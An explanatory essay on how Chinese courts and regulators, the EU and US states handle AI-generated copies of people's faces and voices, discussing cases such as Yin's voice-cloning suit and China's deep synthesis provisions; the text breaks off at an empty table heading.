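# How China, the EU and US states regulate AI copies of a person's face and voice

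## How AI copies a face or voice, and where the law can step in

Generative AI can copy a real person's face from a photograph and a voice from a few seconds of speech. A realistic copy is called a digital replica, and it reproduces the person's likeness, the features by which other people recognise them. Some celebrities license their voices to apps that read text aloud, and companies use replicas in advertising and entertainment. Fraudsters use them to pose as relatives or employers. China, the European Union and a growing number of US states regulate these copies, but their laws apply at different stages and to different people. Whom a law applies to depends on how the copy was made.

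### From a recording to a published clip

Suppose a teacher in Izmir posts lessons on YouTube, and a stranger wants a clip of the teacher saying something the teacher never said. The teacher may have chosen a Creative Commons licence, a standard permission for others to reuse the recording, but that licence does not settle whether anyone may clone the voice. *HEAR Who Said What* (2026), a study that cloned voices from licensed speech collections, does not treat a dataset or copyright licence as consent to cloning, and it restricts its synthetic audio to approved, non-commercial research.

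Other people then gather recordings into a training set. Saygili, Kaplaner and colleagues (2026), in *Alania-2*, describe this step for a Turkish speech system that their company, PatientDesk AI, built for telephone assistants and narration. They started with 9,216 hours of Creative Commons audio from YouTube, removed music, poor recordings and other languages, and trained on 1,772 hours. A larger speech model generated another 16,423 hours, about 90% of the total, using only invented voices. Some training sets are collected without permission. *A Geometry-Limited Identification Floor and Its Consequences for Voice-Clone Attribution* (2026) mentions a public voice-analysis model whose training data reportedly included about 6.95 million clips from commercial video games, used without the voice actors' consent.

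The developer trains the model, and a provider turns it into a product. The law firm bpv Grigorescu explains that EU law defines a provider as whoever develops an AI system, or has one developed, and offers it under their own name. PatientDesk AI both trains models and sells access to them through an API, which lets a customer's software send text and receive speech. According to *E2E-VGuard* (2025), ByteDance, Alibaba and MiniMax offer similar cloning services, in which the customer uploads audio, the server creates an identifier for that speaker, and the customer can then request speech in that voice.

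The stranger uploads twenty seconds of a lesson, declares that the teacher has agreed, and types a sentence, which the service returns as audio. PatientDesk AI labels every response as AI-generated in its headers, technical data that listeners don't hear, and Saygili and colleagues acknowledge that they do not yet watermark the sound itself. The stranger posts the file and a platform distributes it. The teacher has done nothing since posting the lesson. *Not My Voice!* (2024), a classification of harms from speech generators, has a category for people like the teacher, who are "compelled to speak" words they never said and may never have used such a tool.

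In *Deepfake Risks Are Escalating, What Can Be Done?*, Fudan University researchers Xin and Wang (2026) identify four groups in this chain: model developers, application providers, distribution platforms and users. They think responsibility is hard to assign, partly because generative models behave inconsistently. An investigator who cannot reproduce a clip will struggle to show whose choice produced it.

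AI copies a face in the same way, using a photograph instead of a recording. Mantzarlis (2026), in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today*, examined the most-visited "nudifier" websites, which make sexual images out of ordinary photos that users upload. At least two sent the photos to a model they labelled as Qwen, an open-weight model from Alibaba that anyone can download and run. The company that trained the model did not run the sites. Face and voice copying are also merging into one product. *Adding Voice Cloning to Text-to-Audio-Video Models* (2026) describes adding voice cloning to a video generator with one small extra layer, a short round of further training and a brief reference recording.

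### Two ways to clone a voice

The earliest cloning systems stitched together pieces of the speaker's own recordings, according to *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026), so building one required a stock of that person's speech. Fine-tuning reduces the need for recordings but doesn't remove it. It continues training an existing model on one person's recordings, adjusting the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) until it reproduces the voice. The voice company ElevenLabs, in *Voice cloning*, recommends about 30 minutes of high-quality audio for this. Saygili and colleagues need only one to five minutes, because they train just a small add-on for each speaker. Training the add-on takes about two minutes of computing.

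Zero-shot cloning copies a voice without training on the person's speech, so the model's parameters do not change. Azzuni and El Saddik's *Voice Cloning* (2025) describes how a specialised component, such as a speaker encoder, takes a short clip and guides the model towards speech with similar characteristics. ElevenLabs calls its version "few-shot adaptation", but Azzuni and El Saddik use a similar term for fine-tuning on up to five minutes of speech. Zero-shot cloning needs only 3 to 10 seconds of audio, according to *Zero-Shot Voice Cloning for Synthetic Data Augmentation in Children's ASR* (2026). Fine-tuning gave a closer copy in a test by Saygili and colleagues with only four speakers. On a similarity score where 1 is a perfect match, fine-tuned voices scored 0.77 and instant (zero-shot) ones 0.65.

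The two methods differ in who chooses the person to copy. Whoever fine-tunes a model on the teacher has chosen the teacher, holds the recordings and can ask permission before starting. When a system clones a voice from a reference clip, the user chooses both the clip and the words. Alibaba's Qwen team trained the system in the *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* (2026) on more than 5 million hours of speech, and the system needs a 3-second clip to clone a voice. The teacher need not appear in the training data, and the team has no reason to know that the teacher exists. *Rethinking Post-Training for Expressive Zero-Shot Text-to-Speech* (2026) describes the reference clip as mainly evidence of who is speaking.

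The developer still decides how easy the user's part will be. For fine-tuned voices, PatientDesk AI requires the speaker to read a random sentence aloud in the browser, and software compares the reading with the uploaded recordings. In a test with 13 speakers, this comparison wrongly accepted 0.45% of impostor pairs. For instant clones, the company asks only for the user's statement of consent, which Saygili and colleagues list as a gap. The looser check therefore covers the faster method, which a stranger would naturally choose. Publishing a model removes even that check. The Qwen team released its models under a permissive open-source licence, and anyone who runs such a model on their own computer can clone a voice from a clip without going through a company.

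An incident in February 2026 complicates this account. Pan Tianhong, founder of the Chinese outlet MediaStorm, uploaded a photo of his face to Seedance 2.0, ByteDance's video generator. TechNode (2026) reported that the model produced audio nearly identical to his real voice, although he had supplied no recording. A likely explanation is that ByteDance had trained the model on videos in which Pan speaks. If so, the developer supplied the voice, not the user.

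### Four legal tools

A personality right protects aspects of the person, including their name, portrait, voice and reputation. The holder can license its use but cannot sell it outright. China relies on this right, and a Beijing court has applied it to an AI-generated voice. The central question is identifiability, meaning whether listeners would connect the clip with the teacher.

The right of publicity serves a similar purpose in US state law, where courts and legislatures often treat it as property. The law firm Wiley Rein, in *Is This Real?* (2026), defines it as protection against unauthorised commercial appropriation of a person's name, likeness, voice or other identifying attributes. Because this definition is limited to commercial appropriation, it clearly covers an advertiser who clones the teacher but may not cover a former pupil who does so as a cruel joke. States are now adding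 laws aimed at AI impersonation, such as Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which lets the person or their record label sue.

Data protection law governs the handling of information about identifiable people, including photographs and recordings. In the EU, a company needs a legal ground to process the teacher's clip even if it never generates a copy, so the law can apply to the earliest steps in the chain. Saygili and colleagues describe safeguards of the kind such law calls for: separate consent to the biometric comparison, and deletion of uploaded recordings seven days after training.

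A disclosure duty protects the audience. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, as reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, requires deployers to disclose that a deepfake is artificial. The definition of deployer on Springlex excludes personal, non-professional use. The duty does not depend on consent, so an advertiser who clones the teacher without asking but labels the clip has complied with it, though the advertiser may have broken other laws.

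### Four ways to enforce them

In a private lawsuit, the teacher decides whether to sue, proves that the voice is recognisable and asks for money or an order to stop. This needs no public budget, but the teacher has to find someone to sue, and Xin and Wang describe suspects in China who change servers frequently and hide behind anonymous identities. The maker of the tool is easier to find. Consumer Federation of America's *Draft Complaint* (2026) asks US regulators to act against the voice company Speechify and invokes the ELVIS Act, alleging that Speechify lets users clone a voice after ticking one box.

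A regulator can question a provider, inspect its safeguards and order changes without waiting for a victim to come forward, sometimes even before launch. The law firm Paul, Weiss lists formal investigations by the European Commission, the Irish data protection authority and two British regulators into AI-generated sexualised images such as those from Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI.

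When the law requires a notice on AI copies and fines people who omit it, an authority can easily check whether a given clip carries the notice, but it is harder to spot the clips that don't.

A law can ban the tool itself, making it unlawful to offer. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) bans AI systems intended to make realistic intimate images, video or audio of identifiable people without their consent. It also bans systems for which such output is reasonably foreseeable and reproducible, if the provider has no reasonable and adequate safeguards. On the morning the ban took effect, 2 December 2026, Mantzarlis could still open nine of the ten most-visited nudifier sites in Germany and Italy. That is too early to judge the ban, but the sites' operators had known the date for months. The AI Act applies to providers wherever they are established, as Osborne Clarke's *AI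 Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows, so territorial scope is not the obstacle. Bans can also be challenged in court. Minnesota passed a ban on nudification tools in 2026, but xAI got it blocked before it took effect, according to gen-ai.news' *Elon Musk's xAI Blocks Minnesota's Landmark Ban on AI Nudification Apps* (2026).

### What a sanction costs a developer

A rough way to compare these models is to multiply the chance that an enforcer catches the firm by the cost of the sanction, and compare the result with the revenue at stake. A hypothetical firm sells voice cloning for $19 a month, the price that Consumer Federation of America gives for Speechify's cheapest plan with cloning. The other figures here are invented. With 10,000 subscribers, the firm earns $2.28 million a year. A serious consent check would drive away a fifth of them, costing the firm $456,000 a year in revenue.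 A firm that looks only at money will add the check if the expected yearly cost of sanctions without it is higher than that.

| Sanction | Chance in a year | Cost if it happens | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court award to one person | 5% | $30,000 | $1,500 |
| Large fine | 1% | $10,000,000 | $100,000 |
| Launch blocked for six months | 50% | $1,140,000 | $570,000 |

The award gives the firm no financial reason to run the check, because the firm would have to lose sixteen such cases every year before the check paid for itself. The $10 million fine is more than 300 times larger but is still too small, because the firm has only a 1% chance of paying it. Raising that chance to 5% would bring the fine's expected cost to $500,000, which is enough. Blocking the launch would cost the firm far less than the fine, but where a firm needs approval before it can sell, the regulator does not have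 to find the firm first.

This calculation leaves out legal fees, bad publicity and nervous investors, all of which make a lawsuit more expensive. It also leaves out court orders, which can force a firm to drop a whole feature even when the damages are small. And it assumes that the defendant is a firm that can be identified and has money to collect. Someone who can reopen a nudifier site under a new address is much less likely to pay anything.

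### Signs that a developer has changed its product

Consent checks are the most direct sign of change, provided that users can fail them. Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?*, from 2025, found that four of six companies did not take basic steps against unauthorised cloning. NBC Miami reported that those four asked users only to tick a box, while Descript required a recorded consent statement. ElevenLabs was among the four, but it says it uses a voice check for both of its cloning methods. It concedes that the check cannot guarantee whose recording it is, and its terms make the user responsible for authorised use. A tick box hardly counts as a change, because it shifts blame to the user without stopping anyone.

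A developer can also refuse to copy particular people. When Seedance 2.0 launched in February 2026, it blocked uploads of celebrity faces and made users verify their identity before generating videos of themselves, according to Sixth Tone. Developers can also mark content with a machine-readable signal that AI made it. Mike Masnick wrote on Techdirt in August 2026 that Anthropic had begun to watermark the text its models produce to comply with the AI Act, and was doing so more broadly than he thought the law required. That example concerns text, but it shows that a legal duty can change a product.

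Some safeguards are much harder to see from outside. The European Union regulation mentions data cleaning and refusal training, which happen before release. Even output filters are hard to test. Mantzarlis gave ten nudifier sites a photorealistic AI-generated image, to avoid using a real person's photo, and none rejected it on content grounds. The test therefore could not establish whether the sites would refuse a photo of a real person who had not consented. Mantzarlis suggests that regulators need full access to the sites' processing, or a legal way to test with donated photographs.

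Removing a feature and staying out of a market are the costliest responses, and the easiest to put a date on. TechNode reported that ByteDance suspended the function that had given Pan his own voice. Days later, a vice president of its video app Douyin announced that Seedance 2.0 would temporarily stop generating realistic human faces, and by mid-March ByteDance had halted the model's global rollout. The cause of the halt is less clear, and a law on faces or voices may have played little part. Caixin Global (2026) attributes it to a copyright dispute, and its timeline includes a condemnation by the US actors' union and an intervention by a Japanese minister.

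## China's courts: a recognisable voice belongs to the person

People recognise each other by voice, so listeners who know a voice believe its clone is the owner speaking. The owner then faces the consequences of what the clone said, whether or not anyone earned money from it. This is the main argument for treating a voice as part of the person. The protection covers a schoolteacher as well as a film star, because the voice doesn't need a market price. It also limits the damage a careless contract can do. Voice actors often sign over the copyright in their recordings, but they keep the personality right in their voice.

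The Beijing Internet Court, which specialises in online disputes, applied this idea to AI on 23 April 2024 in Yin v. an intelligent technology company. According to Xinhua's *China's top court sets rules for AI deepfakes and other disputes* (2026), this was China's first case about an infringing AI-generated voice.

### How one recording reached an app

Yin, a voice actor, had recorded audio for a media company that owned the copyright in the recording. Yin later heard the same voice in material Yin had never recorded. *Top court upholds voice rights, curbs AI misuse* (Cao, 2025) mentions online audiobooks, while a case summary from WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, mentions dubbed clips on short-video platforms. Yin screened the audio and traced the voice to a text-to-speech product in an app.

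*涉人工智能典型案例* (2025), a collection of eight AI cases published by the Beijing Internet Court (北京互联网法院), describes how Yin's voice became a commercial product. The media company had passed the audio to a software company. Their agreement let the software company use, copy and modify the material for its own products, commercial or not, according to the official summary translated in National Law Review's *China's Supreme People's Court Designates Generative AI Case as Typical* (2025). The software company used AI to turn a single recording by Yin into a voice that could read any text aloud, then sold it on another company's cloud platform.

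The app operator signed a contract with an intermediary, which placed the order with the software company. The operator then connected its app to the voice through an API. Users typed a sentence, adjusted some settings and received speech in Yin's voice. The operator did not alter the sound.

Yin sued all five companies, none of which had asked Yin about AI. Yin wanted the app operator and the software company to stop and apologise, and claimed 600,000 yuan (roughly $90,000) in compensation.

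### The identifiability test

Article 1023 of China's Civil Code applies the rules on portraits to a natural person's voice, with any necessary changes. Article 1018 defines a portrait as an external image, in a recording, drawing or other medium, by which people can identify a particular person. Under Article 1019, nobody may make, use or publish a portrait without the person's consent unless a law provides otherwise, and nobody may use information technology to fake one.

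Yin had never spoken the sentences in question, so the court had to decide whether a synthetic voice could still be Yin's. It reasoned that a human voice is distinctive and stable, and that people who have heard it often or for a long time can tell whose it is. A synthetic voice is identifiable if the general public, or the public in a relevant field, would connect it with a particular person by its timbre, intonation and pronunciation style. If it is identifiable, the person's right extends to it.

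The judges compared the two voices in court and found them highly consistent on all of these features. They also noted that the software company had built the product from Yin's voice alone, so no other speaker's features had blended in.

The test depends on whether listeners recognise the voice, so it should apply equally to a fine-tuned voice and a zero-shot clone. The reference to a relevant field also helps people like Yin, whose voice may be familiar to audiobook listeners who have never heard the name. Yin's case was easy, but a model trained on thousands of speakers might produce a voice that only somewhat resembles one of them. The court did not say how close the resemblance must be or how many listeners must notice it.

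### Why the copyright holder could not consent for Yin

The media company and the software company argued that they had permission because the copyright owner had agreed to the AI processing. The court rejected this, holding that copyright in a sound recording does not include the power to let others make an AI version of the speaker's voice. The companies' agreement had no legal basis without Yin's informed consent.

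Under the second paragraph of Article 1019, someone who owns the copyright in a picture of a person, such as the photographer, may not publish, copy, distribute, rent out or exhibit it without that person's consent. Article 1023 extends these portrait rules to voices, so a company can own a recording and still need the speaker's consent before it makes the voice say something new.

An AI developer who licenses a collection of speech may use the recordings, but still needs a speaker's permission to clone their voice. A chain of contracts does not remove this requirement, because no company in the chain can pass on a permission that the speaker never gave.

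### Who apologised and who paid

| Defendant | Its part | Apology | Damages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Media company | Supplied the recording | No | Yes |
| Software company | Made and sold the AI voice | Yes | Yes |
| App operator | Offered the voice to users | Yes | No |
| Cloud platform | Hosted the sale | No | No |
| Intermediary | Ordered the voice for the app operator | No | No |

The court ordered the media company and the software company to jointly pay Yin 250,000 yuan (about $37,000), a little over 40% of the amount claimed. It based the sum on the circumstances of the infringement, the market value of similar products and how often people had played the audio. None of the parties appealed.

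According to the summary that National Law Review translated, all five companies had infringed Yin's right by using the voice without permission, but the remedies depended on what Yin had asked for and on each company's fault. The app operator had paid a reasonable price and had good reason to believe that the seller had cleared the rights, so it owed no damages but still had to apologise. No order to stop was needed because the companies had already withdrawn the products.

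Under Article 995 of the Civil Code, the right to demand an apology has no time limit. Article 1000 requires the apology to be proportionate to the conduct and to how widely the harm spread. If a defendant refuses to apologise, the court can publish the judgment or an announcement in the media at the defendant's expense.

The court ordered damages from the two companies closest to the recording, which could most easily have contacted Yin. This approach works well for fine-tuned voices. With zero-shot cloning, however, the user is the person closest to the recording, and the ruling does not settle what checks the toolmaker should have made.

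The Supreme People's Court, China's highest court, named Yin a typical case in May 2025. A typical case shows other judges how the highest court wants similar disputes decided, but it does not bind them as a precedent would in the United States.

### Recognition in an advert and in a group chat

Li, an educator known for advice on parenting, found in 2024 that an online shop was promoting family-education books with clips from Li's talks and lessons. A livestreamer had made the videos for the shop, with a synthetic soundtrack that closely resembled Li's voice. The Beijing court reasoned that viewers were more likely to connect the voice with Li because the books were about Li's own subject. It found that the videos infringed both Li's portrait right and Li's interest in the voice.

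The merchant was jointly liable with the streamer because it had commissioned the videos, had earned money from them and could review them under the platform's rules. A bookseller that saw a well-known educator's face throughout a video should have asked whether the educator had agreed. National Law Review's *Early Jurisprudence from Beijing on the Intersection of Artificial Intelligence, Copyright* (2025) translates the court's comment that merchants cannot escape liability by claiming "passive cooperation" or "no participation in production". The app operator in Yin, by contrast, had bought a finished voice with no obvious sign that anything was wrong.

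In another case, the person copied was not famous and nothing was sold. Cheng and Sun belonged to the same WeChat group for photographers. Sun used AI software to turn Cheng's profile photo into an anime-style picture of Cheng in revealing clothes, then posted it to the group. Cheng objected several times, but Sun kept going, privately sending Cheng distorted pictures with wooden-looking legs and, in some cases, three arms.

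The court found Cheng identifiable even though the picture was a cartoon. The face shape, pose and styling matched the profile photo, and group members could tell from the conversation whom Sun meant. The group picture infringed Cheng's portrait right and damaged Cheng's reputation. No one else saw the private messages, but the court held that they humiliated Cheng and so violated the general personality right, which protects human dignity where no more specific right applies. Sun had to apologise publicly and pay for the emotional harm.

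### A face that viewers no longer recognise

A claim can also fail the identifiability test. Liao makes short videos in historical Chinese costume and has a large following. A company took the videos without permission, replaced Liao's face with another and offered the results to paying users as face-swap templates. The make-up, hairstyle, clothes, lighting, movements and camera cuts stayed the same.

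Liao lost the portrait right claim. The court accepted that a likeness can include more than a face, such as a distinctive body part or a highly recognisable movement. But it held that costume, make-up and lighting are separable from a person, and that viewers of the templates would recognise somebody else.

Liao won the personal information claim. To make the templates, the company had collected videos showing Liao's face and used an algorithm to merge its features with those of another face. This processed Liao's personal information without consent. The company argued that a third party had supplied the face-swap technology, but it was still liable. It had to apologise in writing and compensate Liao for emotional harm.

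Liao had to rely on data protection law because the result showed no trace of Liao's face. Neither data protection law nor the portrait right covers the creative work in the videos, and the court left that claim to whoever holds the rights to them.

### An AI companion modelled on a real person

The defendant in He v. an AI company ran a bookkeeping app that let users create an "AI companion", choose its name and picture, and decide whether it was their partner, sibling or parent. Many users chose He, a public figure, and uploaded He's photographs.

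The company argued that users were responsible for this, but the court looked at how the app was designed. The company's algorithms sorted the He characters by relationship and recommended them to other users. A "training" function let users contribute text, photos and animated expressions, which the software filtered and turned into material for the character. During a chat, the app could send flirtatious lines and picture stickers of He, so that users felt they were talking to the real person.

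The judges found that the company had organised and encouraged the infringement and had helped to create the virtual He, so it was liable as a content provider and could not claim to be a neutral technical service. They found that it had violated He's name, portrait and general personality rights, and ordered it to apologise publicly and pay damages. The company appealed but later withdrew the appeal.

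This was a significant step, since the company had supplied none of the uploaded photographs. But the ruling rests on features that encouraged people to copy He. A general-purpose voice tool that accepts any clip does much less to steer its users, so a similar claim against its maker might fail.

### The Supreme People's Court sets a national line

Until September 2026, judges outside Beijing had only individual cases to guide them on AI copies. On 7 September the Supreme People's Court issued its Opinions on Adjudicating Disputes Involving Artificial Intelligence in Accordance with the Law, which took effect the same day. The official text is in the court's *最高法发布《关于依法审理涉人工智能纠纷案件的意见》* (最高人民法院, 2026). The Opinions' 24 provisions also cover subjects from patents to self-driving cars.

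The Opinions create no new law. Zhao, in *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes*, explains that they are a judicial policy document, which ranks below legislation and formal judicial interpretations but has considerable authority in practice. China has no dedicated AI statute, so the Opinions tell judges how to apply existing laws such as the Civil Code and the Personal Information Protection Law. The rules on deep synthesis and labelling are separate, and regulators enforce them against providers. A person whose voice has been cloned still sues under Articles 1019 and 1023.

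Under Article 4 of the Opinions, which covers digital replicas, courts should support a person when someone processes their name or portrait with AI, without consent, to produce and use or publish a recognisable virtual figure. The same applies when someone uses a person's voice as training material, without consent, to generate a recognisable synthetic voice. The voice features mentioned in Article 4 (timbre, intonation and pronunciation style) come directly from Yin. Making the replica misbehave or spread falsehoods can also defame the person copied and anyone else whose reputation suffers.

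Article 4's wording is narrower for voices than for faces. For faces, it refers to processing a portrait, which covers both training on a photograph and uploading one to a finished tool. For voices, it refers to use as training material, which covers fine-tuning but does not obviously cover zero-shot cloning, an easier method that involves no training on the person's speech. A defendant might therefore argue that Article 4 leaves out zero-shot clones, but that argument should fail because the Civil Code articles do not mention training and a policy document cannot narrow a statute.

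Under Article 6, training a model on personal information that someone has lawfully made public is generally not an infringement if the use stays within a reasonable scope and the person has not expressly refused. The developer needs consent if the use significantly affects the person's rights. Judges should consider how sensitive the information is and what uses the person could reasonably have expected when publishing it. Articles 4 and 6 together suggest that a company may train a general speech model on a teacher's public lessons, but needs the teacher's consent before the model speaks in a voice that pupils would recognise as the teacher's.

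The Opinions also cover digital copies of the dead. If someone makes or uses such a copy without authorisation and thereby harms the dead person's name, portrait or reputation, close relatives can sue under Article 994 of the Civil Code. The drafters added this passage after the court's adjudication committee, its highest decision-making body, asked for it, according to *技术不是“免责牌”，人工智能提供者需承担更多社会责任* (2026) in the court's newspaper, 人民法院报.

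### Fault and notice

Under Article 3, the claimant has to show that the defendant was at fault unless a statute provides otherwise. Judges should weigh how autonomous and transparent the system was, what precautions the developer or provider took, what was technically possible, and how far the user could foresee and control the harm. A provider that skips a cheap and effective consent check would be in a weak position under these criteria, although the Opinions do not explicitly require one.

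Article 7 gives providers a safe harbour. When a generative system produces content that violates someone's personality rights, the provider becomes liable if it receives a notice and does not promptly take measures such as stopping the generation of that content. The notice must include preliminary evidence of the infringement and the sender's real identity. A user who deliberately prompts the system into producing infringing content is liable for the harm. In that case, the provider must also act after a notice, such as by blocking the prompts, or the victim can sue both the user and the provider.

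This protection exists because providers can hardly foresee what users will type and cannot review every result, according to Si Yanli of the court's research office, as reported in *China's Top Court Issues First AI Judicial Ruling Guidance* (Lv, 2026). However, 人民法院报 reports that the adjudication committee did not rule out liability without notice under Article 1197 of the Civil Code, which applies when a service knew or should have known of an infringement and did nothing. Its members objected to companies taking the profits without the responsibility. But the Opinions contain no separate article on this point, so it remains unclear when an infringement is obvious enough to make a provider liable without notice.

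### Injunctions for harm that spreads quickly

Because a clip spreads long before a lawsuit ends, Article 997 of the Civil Code lets a person ask for an injunction where delay would cause harm that is difficult to repair. Article 8 of the Opinions applies this to AI. *最高法发布首部涉人工智能司法裁判规则文件* (刘, 2026) reports Si's example of a victim of a face-swapped sexual rumour. If the victim has evidence, the court can order the user to stop and the platform and the AI provider to take measures.

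On 16 September 2026 the Supreme People's Court illustrated the standard with a case that did not involve AI, described in *守好网络法治防线 护航数字经济行稳致远* (2026) in its newspaper, 人民法院报. Two video bloggers, with more than 20 million followers between them, had incited abuse of a third blogger and continued after the victim sued. The court granted an injunction. Judges should consider how fast and how widely the content is spreading, whether later compensation could make up for the harm, and whether the order goes further than it needs to. Shen Weixing of Tsinghua University, interviewed in China Daily's *Legal guidelines 'seat belt' for artificial intelligence use* (2026), also emphasises that an injunction must go no further than necessary, so that AI platforms have room to develop.

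The same set of typical cases included Li's, which the Beijing court had decided before the Opinions existed. Chinese courts do not appear to have published a judgment applying the Opinions to a cloned face or voice, so it is too early to know how readily judges will order AI providers to act.

### Small awards and difficult proof

Critics of this approach can point to the small awards. Yin sued five companies and won a total of 250,000 yuan from two of them. The hypothetical voice-cloning firm described earlier would have to lose thirteen cases like Yin's every year before a serious consent check saved it money. The Beijing court's collection gives no amounts for the later cases, but nothing in those cases suggests that the awards were much larger or smaller.

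One exception is that the Opinions support punitive damages for consumers defrauded by a fake celebrity endorsement. These damages could cost a seller far more than the celebrity's own claim, which helps to deter fake adverts, but they do not help a person like Cheng, whom nobody impersonated to sell anything.

Victims also have trouble proving their claims. 人民法院报, the court's own newspaper, lists difficulty in gathering evidence, missing complaint channels and high legal costs among the obstacles they face, and gives these as the reason for Article 8. Yin was fortunate to have a trail of contracts, but someone who suspects that a large model has learned their voice cannot inspect its training data. In copyright cases, a developer that denies infringement has to produce evidence about its data sources and training process. For personality claims, Article 17 requires judges to guide the parties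 on evidence and to use experts and technical investigators where necessary, which helps victims but does not shift the burden of proof.

The difficulty of proving fault varies with the defendant, however. In Yin and Li, fault meant lacking permission, which is easy to show when the defendant has used a recording of a known person. A victim can also make a provider's fault easier to prove by sending a notice, since a provider that ignores it has little excuse. In data protection claims like Liao's, Article 69 of the Personal Information Protection Law requires a company whose processing causes harm to prove that it was not at fault. A victim can also obtain some remedies without proving fault, as in Yin, where the app operator had to apologise although it had not knowingly done anything wrong.

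Cases are harder when someone clones a voice at home with an open model and posts the clip under a false name. A court can still order the platform to take the clip down. But the victim has no AI provider to notify, and nobody can stop the person from posting more clips until the victim identifies them.

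## China's regulators: duties on the provider before and after launch

To sue over a copy of their face or voice, a person has to notice it, know who is responsible and be able to pay a lawyer. Many people never notice the copy. A teacher whose lessons a stranger has cloned, for example, may never come across the clip. When a fraudster phones a parent in a child's cloned voice, the parent loses the money, but the right in the voice belongs to the child. Chen Bing, a competition lawyer at Nankai University, writes in *构建良性治理生态，促进数字虚拟人技术发展应用* (2026) that such copying is cheap, spreads fast and is hard to prove.

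The makers of cloning tools are also far fewer than their possible victims. China had more than 6,600 AI companies in June 2026, according to Xinhua, and only some of them copy faces or voices. Yin's judgment protected only Yin, but a regulator that makes one of these companies check for consent protects everyone whose photo or recording a customer might later upload.

The company also holds evidence that a claimant lacks. Its logs record who uploaded the clip and what the user typed, and its engineers know what data the model was trained on. A regulator can demand this information without proving that a particular person was harmed. It can also act before anyone is harmed, when changing the product is cheapest.

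China set up this kind of supervision before any of its courts had ruled on an AI voice. Its first rules aimed at face and voice copying were the *Provisions for the Administration of Deep Synthesis* (2022), which took effect on 10 January 2023. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, issued them jointly with the industry and public security ministries.

### The deep synthesis provisions

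Deep synthesis is the regulators' term for technology that generates or edits text, images, sound, video or virtual scenes. Article 23 names text-to-speech, voice conversion, face generation and face swapping. The law firm Han Kun, in *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (2026), thinks that short-video platforms, AI dubbing tools and virtual idol apps may all fall within the provisions. The duties fall mainly on service providers, which offer the tool to the public, and "technical supporters", which supply the technology behind it. In Yin's case the app operator would probably have been a provider and the software company a technical supporter.

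Article 14 of the *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022; full English text in AGORA) is the most relevant to likeness. A company that offers a function for editing biometric information, such as faces and voices, must prompt its users to notify the person whose information they are editing and get that person's separate consent. Separate consent, a term from the Personal Information Protection Law, means agreement to this particular use, so a company cannot simply include it in its general terms. The duty to prompt also covers technical supporters, so a company that sells cloning through an API cannot leave the prompt to its customers' apps.

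Article 14 covers "editing" a face or voice, whereas Article 15, on security assessments, covers both generating and editing. The maker of a text-to-speech clone could therefore argue that Article 14 does not apply because the clone generates new speech and edits nothing. That reading would exclude the most common case from Article 14. It would not help the company much, because the Personal Information Protection Law treats biometric data as sensitive and requires separate consent to process it.

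Several duties apply before launch or close to it:

- Under Article 15, anyone who provides a tool for generating or editing faces or voices must carry out a security assessment. The company may do this itself or hire a professional body.
- Under Article 20, a provider must assess any new product or function that has "public opinion properties or capacity for social mobilization".
- Under Article 19, providers with those properties must file their algorithm with the regulator and display the filing number. Technical supporters must file too.
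- Under Article 13, app stores must check a service's assessment and filing, and act against services that break the rules, for instance by refusing to list them.

Local regulators apply the phrase about public opinion more broadly than its wording suggests, according to Huang Chunlin, a lawyer at the firm Huiye, in *数字虚拟人新规解读和对零售行业的主要影响及合规建议*. The filing is not formally a licence, and under the 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms a provider files within ten working days of starting the service. But the app store check gives the filing much of a licence's effect, since a consumer app reaches few customers if no store will carry it.

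Once the service is running, the provider must verify each user's real identity, for instance through a phone or identity card number, and must not let unverified users publish (Article 9). It must review what users upload and what the system produces, by software or by hand, and keep a database of features for recognising illegal content (Article 10). It must open a channel for complaints and publish the time limits for answering them (Article 12). It must put a technical mark on everything the service generates (Article 16) and a conspicuous label on cloned speech, generated faces and face swaps that might mislead the public (Article 17). Article 18 forbids anyone to remove the mark or the label.

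If inspectors find a serious security risk, Article 21 lets them ask the company to stop registering users or suspend the service. The provisions set no fines of their own, but Article 22 refers to other laws. For a face or voice, the heaviest penalties are in the Personal Information Protection Law, which allows fines of up to 50 million yuan (about $7.4 million) or 5% of the previous year's turnover for a serious violation.

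### A prompt instead of proof

Article 14 requires the provider to remind the user to get consent, but none of the 25 articles requires the provider to see proof of it. A tick box would probably be enough to comply, and it would not stop the stranger who cloned the teacher.

The stranger has, however, already registered under a real name, and the provider keeps logs, so the police can find out who made the clip after a complaint. This makes the stranger easier to trace than the anonymous suspects Xin and Wang describe, and it should deter casual abuse such as Sun's pictures of Cheng. Tracing doesn't help a victim who never complains, and a professional fraudster can register with somebody else's phone number.

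The review of uploads under Article 10 fills part of the gap, mainly for famous people. A reviewer or a face-matching program can spot a film star's photograph, but nobody at the company can tell whether a photograph of an unknown teacher shows the person uploading it. For people who are not famous, only a check on the speaker or sitter would work. PatientDesk AI, for example, makes a speaker read a random sentence aloud before it fine-tunes a voice. Such checks intrude on privacy, because the company must collect new biometric data from the person it is trying to protect. That may be a reason to delete the data quickly, but it hardly justifies skipping the check.

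A second gap is that the provisions regulate internet services, so they do not cover someone who clones a voice at home with an open model. The first company that person deals with is the platform where the clip appears.

### Training data, complaints and labels

Article 7 of the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since 15 August 2023, requires providers to use training data and underlying models from lawful sources. If the data contain personal information, the provider needs the person's consent or another legal basis. The measures apply only to services offered to the public in China, so they do not cover a laboratory that trains a voice model and keeps it in-house.

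Under the measures, a complaint can also lead to more than the removal of one clip. Article 15 repeats the duty to run a complaints channel with published time limits. Article 14 requires a provider that discovers illegal content to stop generating and transmitting it, delete it, correct the problem, for example by training the model further, and report to the regulator. For the teacher, that could mean that the service no longer produces the voice at all. A court can order something similar, and since September 2026 the Supreme People's Court has told judges to hold providers liable for ignoring a notice. However, complaining to a provider is free and doesn't require a lawyer.

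The third set of rules is the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Methods for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which four agencies issued in March 2025 and which took effect on 1 September. The deep synthesis provisions had put labelling almost entirely on the company that generates the content, whereas the 2025 measures divide the work among the parties that handle a clip as it is made and distributed.

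| Who | What they must do |
|---|---|
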